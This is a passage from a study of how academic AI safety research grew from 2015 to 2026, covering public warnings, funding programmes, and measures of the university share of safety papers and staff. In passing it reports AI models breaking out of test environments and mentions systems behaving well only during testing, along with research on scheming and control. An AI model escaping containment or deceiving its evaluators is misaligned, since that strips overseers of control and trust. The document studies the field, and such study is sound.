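The May 2023 statement is a single sentence, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names among the signatories Russell, Peter Norvig, professors from Chinese universities, and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Richard Sutton. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but no leaders from Meta did. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. In 2015 the organisers had won broad support by leaving extinction out, but the 2023 statement was about nothing else. It did not say what anyone should do, so a company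 could sign it and carry on training larger models.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues circulated *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in October 2023, and *Science* published it the following May. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also proposed requiring developers to make a "safety case", a structured argument that a system stays within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices already do. Stricter rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain abilities and relax if progress slowed, so people who disagreed about the pace of progress could agree on the policy. They wanted governments to be ready to license the most capable systems and, if necessary, halt their development.

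Bengio and colleagues list several technical problems from the 2015 research priorities, such as robustness, but also the possibility that a system behaves well only during testing. Bostrom's treacherous turn thus appeared in one of the world's leading scientific journals as an ordinary research problem. They wrote that nobody knew whether technical work could solve the problems in time. The group was less independent of industry than its members' affiliations suggest. Several were founders of AI companies or advisers to them, and Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind after they wrote the article.

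The statement of 22 October 2025 went furthest. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Signatories disagreed about whether this was a ban. One called it an unequivocal global ban in Asia Times, while Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The difference may be slight in practice, because a broad scientific consensus would have to include both LeCun and Hinton. FLI soon reported almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates, but also those of pop singers, a prince and former members of Congress, so the total is weak evidence of what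 scientists think. This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

### Warnings in 2026

Some company scientists again joined a public warning in September 2026. More than 20 researchers published a paper through a Cambridge University programme, arguing that AI able to automate AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and compress years of progress into months. Hinton and Bengio wrote it with OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz, among others. Horvitz had commissioned the sceptical 2009 panel and still doubted in 2015 that such an explosion was possible.

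The researchers now had measurements, which I. J. Good had lacked when he described an intelligence explosion in 1965. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, they cited Anthropic data showing that the share of its research and development done by AI with only light supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. They tentatively extrapolated that AI might carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. The rising share does not show that an intelligence explosion has begun, because the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest.

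Incidents also drew in specialists from outside the alignment field. After AI models broke out of their test environments that summer, over 400 scientists called for an international body to record such failures and eventually publish them. David Lie, a Toronto professor, told BetaKit that the organisers had consulted people in both AI and computer security (Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). In September, Paul Christiano, who had received one of FLI's first grants, said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In 2015 hardly any professor had publicly proposed slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI systems, but Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm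 over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured doing so.

### Public and philanthropic money

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the first large public programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in February 2023. It offered $20 million, part of it from Open Philanthropy. Applicants had to show how a whole system, not just the part that learns, would stay within stated safety limits, even in conditions its designers had not foreseen. The programme was close to what Dietterich had proposed to FLI in 2015, but its budget was nearly three times that of FLI's entire first round.

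The British government set up a taskforce in April 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and initially gave it far more money for internal research than for grants. The institute later added grants for outside researchers, first for making society more resilient to AI and then, from July 2025, for alignment. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funded work on the basic science of AI safety.

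| Programme | Started | Amount | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023 | $20m | $10.9m in the first round |
| UK institute, systemic safety grants | 2024 | £8.5m | 20 in the first phase, up to £200,000 each |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | C$50m over five years | Ten first grants of C$100,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI safety science | 2025 | $10m | 27 |
| UK institute, Alignment Project | 2025 | £15m, later £27m | 60 in the first round, up to £1m each |
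| Canada and Germany, for LawZero | 2026 | Up to C$300m | One organisation |

The money promised to LawZero is well over twice the total for the American, British and Schmidt programmes in the table. Universities are the NSF's usual grantees and received nearly all of its money, as well as most of the money from Schmidt Sciences. The British schemes also accepted companies and non-profits. LawZero is not a university, so public spending on AI safety can rise steeply while the academic part of it shrinks.

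Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and focused it more on crime and national security. The institute kept its alignment research, and it enlarged the Alignment Project after OpenAI and Microsoft joined the funders. Canada's institute put $1 million into joint research with the British institute, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. The American government also dropped "safety" from its institute's name in 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

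The NSF programme held two rounds, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. In 2025 the NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants in other fields, and the White House proposed cutting its budget by over half, though Congress rejected most of that cut. In its AI plan of July 2025, the administration still called for research on interpretability, control and robustness. Professors could therefore still apply for grants for much the same work under other headings, but with less confidence that the NSF would have the money.

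### The International AI Safety Report and a new association

Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 asked Bengio to chair a review of the scientific evidence, roughly like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reviews of climate science. His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. According to Bengio's website, more than 100 independent experts, nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the latest report. Many were professors, and younger researchers did much of the writing.

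The experts describe what AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the known safeguards work, but they do not recommend policies, so people who disagree about regulation can work on the same text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites about 700 works, from computer security to law, and marks those that came from AI companies. One of the cited works is the Singapore Consensus of 2025, in which Bengio, Russell and many others set out research priorities for assessing AI systems, building trustworthy ones and controlling them after release. It covers similar topics to FLI's 2015 priorities, but the researchers who wrote it had government support and language models to study.

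Academics also formed a scholarly society, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, with Russell as its first president. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, at the headquarters of the OECD, and its second a year later at UNESCO. The field had previously relied on workshops at conferences run by others. They chose the association's name to help bring together safety and ethics researchers, who had mostly worked apart. After two conferences, it is too early to tell whether the two groups will start to write papers together.

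### Whether the warnings brought researchers in

Universities had begun to work on AI safety before Hinton and Bengio gave their warnings in 2023, and public funding was already being arranged. Steinhardt, Krueger, Hadfield-Menell and Bowman had all started their groups by 2022. The NSF announced its programme a month before the pause letter, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote that it had taken about a year to negotiate, so the talks began well before ChatGPT. The surveys do not show that the warnings persuaded many of Hinton and Bengio's colleagues, as support for giving safety a higher priority hardly changed between 2022 and 2023.

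The British taskforce, the Bletchley meeting and the report that Bengio chairs all came after the public alarm. Ministers had shown little interest in AI safety before then. Government money takes time to reach researchers. The first British grants for alignment research arrived in 2026, so most of the doctoral students they support will finish near the end of the decade.

The effect of the warnings is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which within a few months gave Bengio his reason to worry, students something to experiment on, and companies a reason to hire them. A student who took up alignment in the autumn of 2023 might have read Hinton's interviews, but she had probably also used ChatGPT. The warnings probably mattered most to senior people like those who had approached Krueger in private from 2021 onwards. They already had doubts, and after May 2023 they could express them alongside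 distinguished colleagues.

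## How the academic share is measured and how it changed

Universities did far more AI safety research in 2026 than in 2015, but so did companies, non-profits and government institutes, so growth alone does not show that the field became more academic. The university share is the fraction of all AI safety work done at universities, which differs from the safety share, the fraction of all AI research papers that are about AI safety. If university researchers wrote twice as many safety papers as before and companies wrote four times as many, the safety share might well rise while the university share fell.

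There is fairly good evidence that the safety share at the leading conferences has risen steeply since 2019. The evidence on the university share is much weaker, because nobody has measured it in the same way from 2014 to 2026 and the existing estimates cover different kinds of work.

### What counts as AI safety

The simplest definition is that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find this definition appealing but argue that it is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. It covers both a study of a hiring program that rejects women and a study of an AI system that deceives its developers, though many people who use the term mainly mean the second kind of research.

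Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a definition nearly as broad. It covers research on making AI systems do what people intend in real-world use, with few harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness, explanation, bias, testing, alignment and systems that cooperate well with people. It excludes most research on privacy, surveys of researchers and research agendas. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a research agenda, so it would not ordinarily count, although it set out many of the problems the field studies.

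Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, uses a much narrower definition, limited to aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Silva took this definition from the safety frameworks of AI companies to criticise it. Of the papers that met it, only 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, and none named Black communities. Among papers on AI ethics, 78% mentioned such harm. The choice of definition therefore affects whose problems the field appears to work on.

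The same project can fall on either side of the line:

| Research project | ETO's definition | Silva's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Making an image classifier withstand noisy pictures | Safety | Reliability |
| Making a chatbot withstand malicious prompts | Safety | Safety |
| Measuring racial bias in a language model | Safety | Usually ethics |
| Training a model without exposing private data | Usually not safety | Ethics |
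| Policy for preventing AI catastrophes | Usually not safety | Safety |

### The safety share at three conferences

The most detailed series covers every paper accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. Its compilers used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: the safety of advanced AI; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. Of the 55,794 papers, 2,328 were placed in the first class.

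| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold, but their share of accepted papers grew only 25-fold because the conferences were also growing fast. The largest jump came in 2024, when the number of safety papers more than tripled while the total number of accepted papers rose by about a third. Writing and reviewing a paper takes months, so many of the 2024 papers were probably written in the first year or so after ChatGPT appeared.

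The figures for 2026 are incomplete because the count ended before that year's NeurIPS. This probably affects the percentage very little, since the three conferences have had similar safety shares, but the full-year number of safety papers will be well above 999. ICLR and ICML together accepted nearly 12,000 papers in 2026, up from about 7,000 the year before.

A more serious weakness is that a model judged each paper from its abstract. An abstract can mention safety to make routine work sound important, or omit it even when the work is closely related to safety. The compilers published their instructions to the model and its reasoning for each paper, so anyone can check individual decisions. The count also omits workshops, company reports and forum posts, where much safety research first appears. It therefore measures how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, but is a poor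 guide to the size of the field.

Silva got very similar results from 69,290 papers at ten conferences, including some on language and on AI ethics. The safety share of these papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the three conferences above supplied 59% of Silva's papers, and both counts used almost the same four classes and relied on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

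Silva tested the method by having a model from a different family repeat the work on a sample. The two models' labels matched 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, and 85% of the time on whether that concern was central enough for the paper to count. Silva's first pass picked out 3,172 safety papers, and the second, stricter pass kept 2,182, so nearly a third of the total depends on how central safety must be. The share rose in much the same way before the second pass, so the upward trend does not depend on that threshold.

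The choice of definition affects the growth rate far more. Ethics papers made up between 5% and 7% of Silva's total throughout, and safety papers outnumbered them for the first time in 2025. If both count as safety, the share rose from 5.1% in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025, growing about two and a half times instead of thirteen. Someone who thinks that research on discrimination was always safety research would therefore consider the field well established by 2020, although it hardly existed under the narrow definition.

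Part of the narrow growth also comes from a change in what AI researchers study. Under Silva's rules, protecting an image classifier against deliberately altered pictures is reliability research, while protecting a language model against malicious prompts is safety research. A professor who switched from image classifiers to language models around 2023 would have started producing safety papers without much change in her methods or motives. Nobody has estimated how many of the new papers came from such switches.

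Most of these papers are only loosely related to Bostrom's concerns. At the three machine-learning conferences, the largest topics were interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model (657 papers), training for alignment (457), resistance to attacks (298) and red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave (286). There were 34 papers on scheming and deception, and nine on controlling a model that might be working against its users. Silva found even fewer on such subjects. Interpretability might still help expose a deceptive machine, so a paper's topic alone does not show whether it is relevant to Bostrom's concerns.

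### Georgetown's figure of 2%

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023. That is about 2% of all AI research, a much lower share than in the recent conference counts. Staff labelled a set of articles by hand according to the broad definition. Their colleagues wrote rules based mostly on keywords, used them to label many more articles, and trained a program on those articles. The program then sorted every English-language AI article in a very large database. ETO warns that the program makes mistakes and that the totals are estimates.

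The broad definition gives 2% and the narrow one 8.3% mainly because the two figures cover different years. From 2019 to 2023, the three machine-learning conferences accepted 22,661 papers, of which 215, just under 1%, were about safety by the narrow definition. The broad definition gives about twice that share for roughly the same years, as expected from a definition that counts more papers.

The denominator explains the rest. If 45,000 articles are 2% of the total, ETO counted more than two million articles. Most of these did not appear at a leading conference, and many presumably apply existing methods to practical problems, such as predicting crop yields. Safety makes up a larger share of the papers at leading conferences. In Silva's data for 2020, safety and ethics together made up 5% of papers, or at least 3% without the specialist ethics conferences.

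An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, also gave 2%, for 2017 to 2022. The two editions have five of their six years in common, so the matching figures are not good evidence that the share stayed the same. The number of safety articles roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, but they remained a small fraction of AI research because the field as a whole was also growing. Most of the surge at the leading conferences came after these data end.

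### Spending and staff, 2014 to 2017

The earliest estimates of the university share are based on funding. In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Seb Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked on existential risk from superintelligent machines. He estimated a total of $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, and loosely forecast about $9 million for 2017. The underlying data label each group as academic, industrial or non-profit, so readers can calculate how much of the money universities spent.

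| Year | Technical research | University part | All AI safety work | University part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.95m | 0% | $1.75m | 46% |
| 2015 | $2.35m | 0% | $3.28m | 28% |
| 2016 | $4.66m | 26% | $6.56m | 44% |

The two columns of percentages differ mainly because Farquhar counted Bostrom's institute as academic but classed its work as strategy, not technical research. In 2014 the institute accounted for all the university spending, and MIRI for all the technical spending. The technical column is the better guide to when computer science departments took up the subject. The university share in that column rose from zero to 26% in 2016, when recipients began spending the 2015 grants, and Farquhar expected it to stay there in 2017. In the wider column, the university share was nearly half at both the start and the end of the period.

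The zeros also result partly from how Farquhar defined safety research. He left out work on verification, control and transparency that people did for reasons other than AI safety, because he could not easily judge its relevance or find its budgets. For example, he counted André Platzer's work on aircraft safety only when FLI paid for some of it. By the broad definition, universities were already doing a great deal of safety research in 2014.

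Measuring research by spending overstates the part played by companies. Farquhar assumed that each industry researcher cost about $300,000 a year, and noted that several people had moved to Google DeepMind and OpenAI from universities and non-profits. Such a move could raise the cost of someone's work about tenfold even if the work stayed the same.

At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows, and Farquhar thought it was still the largest technical group. DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain each had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5. With so few people in the field, one new centre could change the university share by several percentage points.

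### The argument that academics were undercounted

Three years later a doctoral student argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that such estimates missed most of the useful work at universities. The student guessed that perhaps a third of dedicated safety research took place there, then tried to estimate how much other academics contributed without calling their work safety research.

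The method starts from the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which the essay put at 84,000 to 103,000. Let C be the fraction of their work that makes AI more capable and S the fraction that makes present systems safer. Let CS be the part of the capability work that also helps with present safety, and SL the part of present safety work that also helps with the long-term problem. The relevant fraction of all their work is then

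(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

If C is 90%, CS is 5%, S is 2% and SL is 10%, the relevant fraction is 0.65%, equivalent to 585 people out of 90,000 academics. The essay assumed that work was 80% less effective if it was not aimed at the long-term problem, which would reduce the 585 to 117. That is still large compared with the number of regular contributors to the main alignment forum, of whom the essay's author knew 37 who worked on the subject full time.

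The estimate of the academic contribution depends on SL, which multiplies both terms. If research on present systems does not help with much more capable ones, SL is zero and so is the academic contribution, however many academics there are. One reader replied that alignment probably needs the full attention of people who are trying to solve it. He guessed that the dedicated groups had done about 70% of the work by value, and said that the essay's nine examples of academic contributions came from two decades, while the dedicated groups had produced two more important ones in the previous year. Others pointed out that nearly every cause looks less neglected if one includes neighbouring fields. The essay makes a persuasive case that the early estimates left something out, but its own numbers are too uncertain to replace them.

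### The 620 technical staff of 2025

A September 2025 list of organisations includes 70 technical groups and estimates that the active ones employed the equivalent of 620 full-time people. Another 489 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. The same compiler had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022, so the field had more than doubled in three years.

Sixteen of the active technical groups on this list are at universities, and together they have about 130 people, a fifth of the total. The largest are the Stanford Center for AI Safety, with 20 people, and David Krueger's group, with 15. David Bau's group has 12, and Russell's centre at Berkeley and the groups of Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Sharon Li and Yaodong Yang have 10 each. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together have 90 people on the list. The rest work at non-profits, start-ups, training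 programmes and government bodies, including 50 at Britain's AI Security Institute.

A member of the Berkeley centre objected that the list counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses many who do the work elsewhere, which he said was certainly true of technical research in universities. He also called the figure of ten people for his own centre a major undercount, suggested 18 instead, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. The compiler largely agreed and gave the example of a language-model researcher who spends half her time on new alignment methods but is not on the list.

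Correcting the Berkeley figure alone would raise the university share by about one percentage point. If every university group were undercounted by the same factor, there would be about 236 academics, a third of the total. But the company figures may also be too low, and no one has checked them in the same way. The non-technical list may include too many people. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre thought that only about a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on questions specific to very advanced AI.

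The list can't show how the university share changed, because it gives only a founding year and a 2025 size estimate for each organisation. Projecting it backwards would mean assuming that every group was as large when it began as it is now. This would give DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2016, when Farquhar put the number at three or four. Some of the founding years are also doubtful. Krueger's group appears under 2016, five years before he became a professor. Measuring the change would require staff numbers for every group in each year, including groups that have since closed or left universities.

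### Who writes the safety papers

Papers might provide a better history because they carry dates and affiliations. The count at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS used a full-text search of the safety papers for names on a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model checked each match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers (56%) had a link to one of these. By 2026, the share had fallen to 16%, or 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text, while the number of papers without a link had risen from four to 804.

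The 2019 figure is fragile because it is based on only nine papers, each accounting for eleven percentage points. The search also misses some links, perhaps one in ten. Neither problem could plausibly explain 804 papers. Most of the recent growth has come from people outside the network of dedicated safety organisations and funders, which fits Krueger's description of a field that took up alignment because its methods had become useful.

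Many of those people are probably academics, but "outside" and "academic" are different categories. The list of safety organisations includes Mila, which has close university ties and led 46 papers, close to the highest count for any organisation. It also includes Open Philanthropy, and 120 papers acknowledge funding from it. So a Berkeley professor with an Open Philanthropy grant counts as inside the network, and an engineer at a company that is not on the list counts as outside it.

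Training programmes also make papers harder to attribute. In this count, a doctoral student's paper belongs to MATS if MATS hosted the work, even if the programme appears only in the acknowledgements. A study that relies on the affiliations under the title might assign the same paper to the student's university. MATS ranks first in this count, with 48 papers.

*What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis by social science doctoral students, has this second problem. They chose 200 influential safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and mapped who wrote with whom. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each produced more of the papers than any university. But elite universities ranked highest on a measure of how strongly an institution is tied to other well-connected institutions, because the companies wrote more among themselves. Fewer than a tenth of the authors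 had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of the best-connected quarter. Most of them had moved between sectors in mid-career, as Anca Dragan and Samuel Bowman did.

Readers objected that the selection was small and drew on one community's canon. They also suspected that fellows and borrowed mentors made universities look more central than they were. The students accepted that this was possible. Their map is useful evidence that people and ideas pass through universities, but 200 hand-picked papers cannot establish what fraction of the field's work is done there.

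The broad definition gives a very different result. In ETO's data for 2019 to 2024, seven of the ten organisations with the most safety articles are universities, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is third, and the other two are companies. ETO doesn't publish an overall university share, but its figures allow a rough estimate of the companies' share. American organisations contributed to 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, so there were about 56,000 in all. The ten most productive companies contributed to fewer than 1,800, or about 3%. Counting smaller companies and missing affiliations would raise that share somewhat. If AI safety includes all work on bias, robustness and explanation, large companies do very little of it and universities probably do most.

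The broad field is also spread much more widely across the world. Between 2019 and 2024, the yearly number of safety articles rose 66% in the United States, 365% in China and, from a low base, nearly sixteenfold in India. A count of researchers at dedicated safety organisations would miss nearly all of those in India and China.

Safety research could be mostly academic simply because AI research is, so AI research in general is a useful comparison. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, used authors' employers to classify 127,000 AI preprints, which are papers posted online before or instead of formal publication. Among those they could classify, academics alone wrote 62% in 2021 and 65% in 2025. The share with both academic and company authors fell from 30% to 26%, and companies alone wrote about 9% in both years. Over a third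 of the 2025 preprints had no clear affiliation, but most of those in samples the researchers checked by hand were also academic.

The boom in language models did not push universities out of AI publishing, at least by number of papers. Companies and universities wrote papers together less often than they would have if authors had chosen co-authors at random. A university share of about two thirds of safety papers would be normal for AI, while a fifth, the university share in the list of dedicated staff, would be very low. But staff counts and paper counts are hard to compare, because a professor may publish many papers a year and a company's safety team may keep much of its work private.

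### How company and university papers differ

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing", then used a language model to select the matches that were really about safety and reliability, which left 1,178 papers. In the peer-reviewed version, they called the same papers "risk and reliability" research, which shows that the boundary of safety research was again uncertain.

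Many papers have authors at several institutions, so the researchers divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper. Counted this way, the universities produced 438 safety papers and the companies 255, so the universities' share was 63%. That figure is a poor measure of the whole field because it depends on the choice of eleven institutions, which did not include Oxford, Montreal or Tsinghua. The share of each group's own generative AI papers that were about safety or reliability is more informative. It was about one in six for the companies and about one in eight for the universities.

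Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. The universities did far more of the influential work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for particular risks. The universities had 53 papers on medical uses and the companies had nine. On misinformation, the universities had 53 and the companies eight. Both gaps are much larger than the overall difference in output, since the universities published only about 2.3 times as many papers. The counts were closer on false statements and coding errors, with 28 papers from the universities and 24 from the companies. Companies may study such errors more because customers notice them quickly. Neither group published anything in the sample on people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them.

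Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI research, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers averaged 22. In ETO's broader data, the most productive company had 200 citations per safety article, compared with 90 for Carnegie Mellon. Companies can therefore write most of the papers that other researchers use even when universities write most of the papers overall.

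Citation totals depend heavily on a few famous papers, however. Strauss and colleagues' data omit the citations of the paper that introduced InstructGPT, which had about 13,000. Including them would have raised the total for OpenAI's generative AI work in the sample from 17,709 by nearly three quarters. Famous papers also get citations for reasons other than merit, since researchers who experiment on a company's model usually cite the company's paper about it.

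*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to judge from titles whether 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers were about safety. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, though Anthropic may just have begun to publish more about its products. Titles are weak evidence of content, and a blog post and a research paper represent very different amounts of work.

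### The measures side by side

Percentages marked with an asterisk are calculated here from the published counts.

| Measure | Denominator | Result | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share, narrow definition | Papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 | Steeply up |
| Safety share, narrow definition (Silva) | Papers at ten conferences | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 | Steeply up |
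| Safety and ethics together (Silva) | Papers at ten conferences | 5.1% in 2020, 12.4% in 2025* | Up |
| Safety share, broad definition (ETO) | All English-language AI articles | About 2%, 2018–2023 | Unclear |
| University share of technical spending (Farquhar) | Budgets for dedicated technical work | 0% in 2014, 26% in 2016* | Up |
| University share of all spending (Farquhar) | Budgets for all dedicated work | 46% in 2014, 44% in 2016* | Down, then up |
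| University share of technical staff | 620 people at dedicated organisations | About 21% in 2025* | Unknown |
| Papers linked to a safety organisation or funder | Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 56% in 2019, 16% in 2026* | Down |
| University share of safety papers (Strauss and colleagues) | Papers from five companies and six universities | 63%, 2020–2025* | Unknown |
| Ten leading companies' part of safety articles (ETO) | Safety articles, broad definition | About 3%, 2019–2024* | Unknown |
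| Papers written only by academics (Maganur and Kejriwal) | All AI preprints with a known affiliation | 62% in 2021, 65% in 2025* | Nearly flat |
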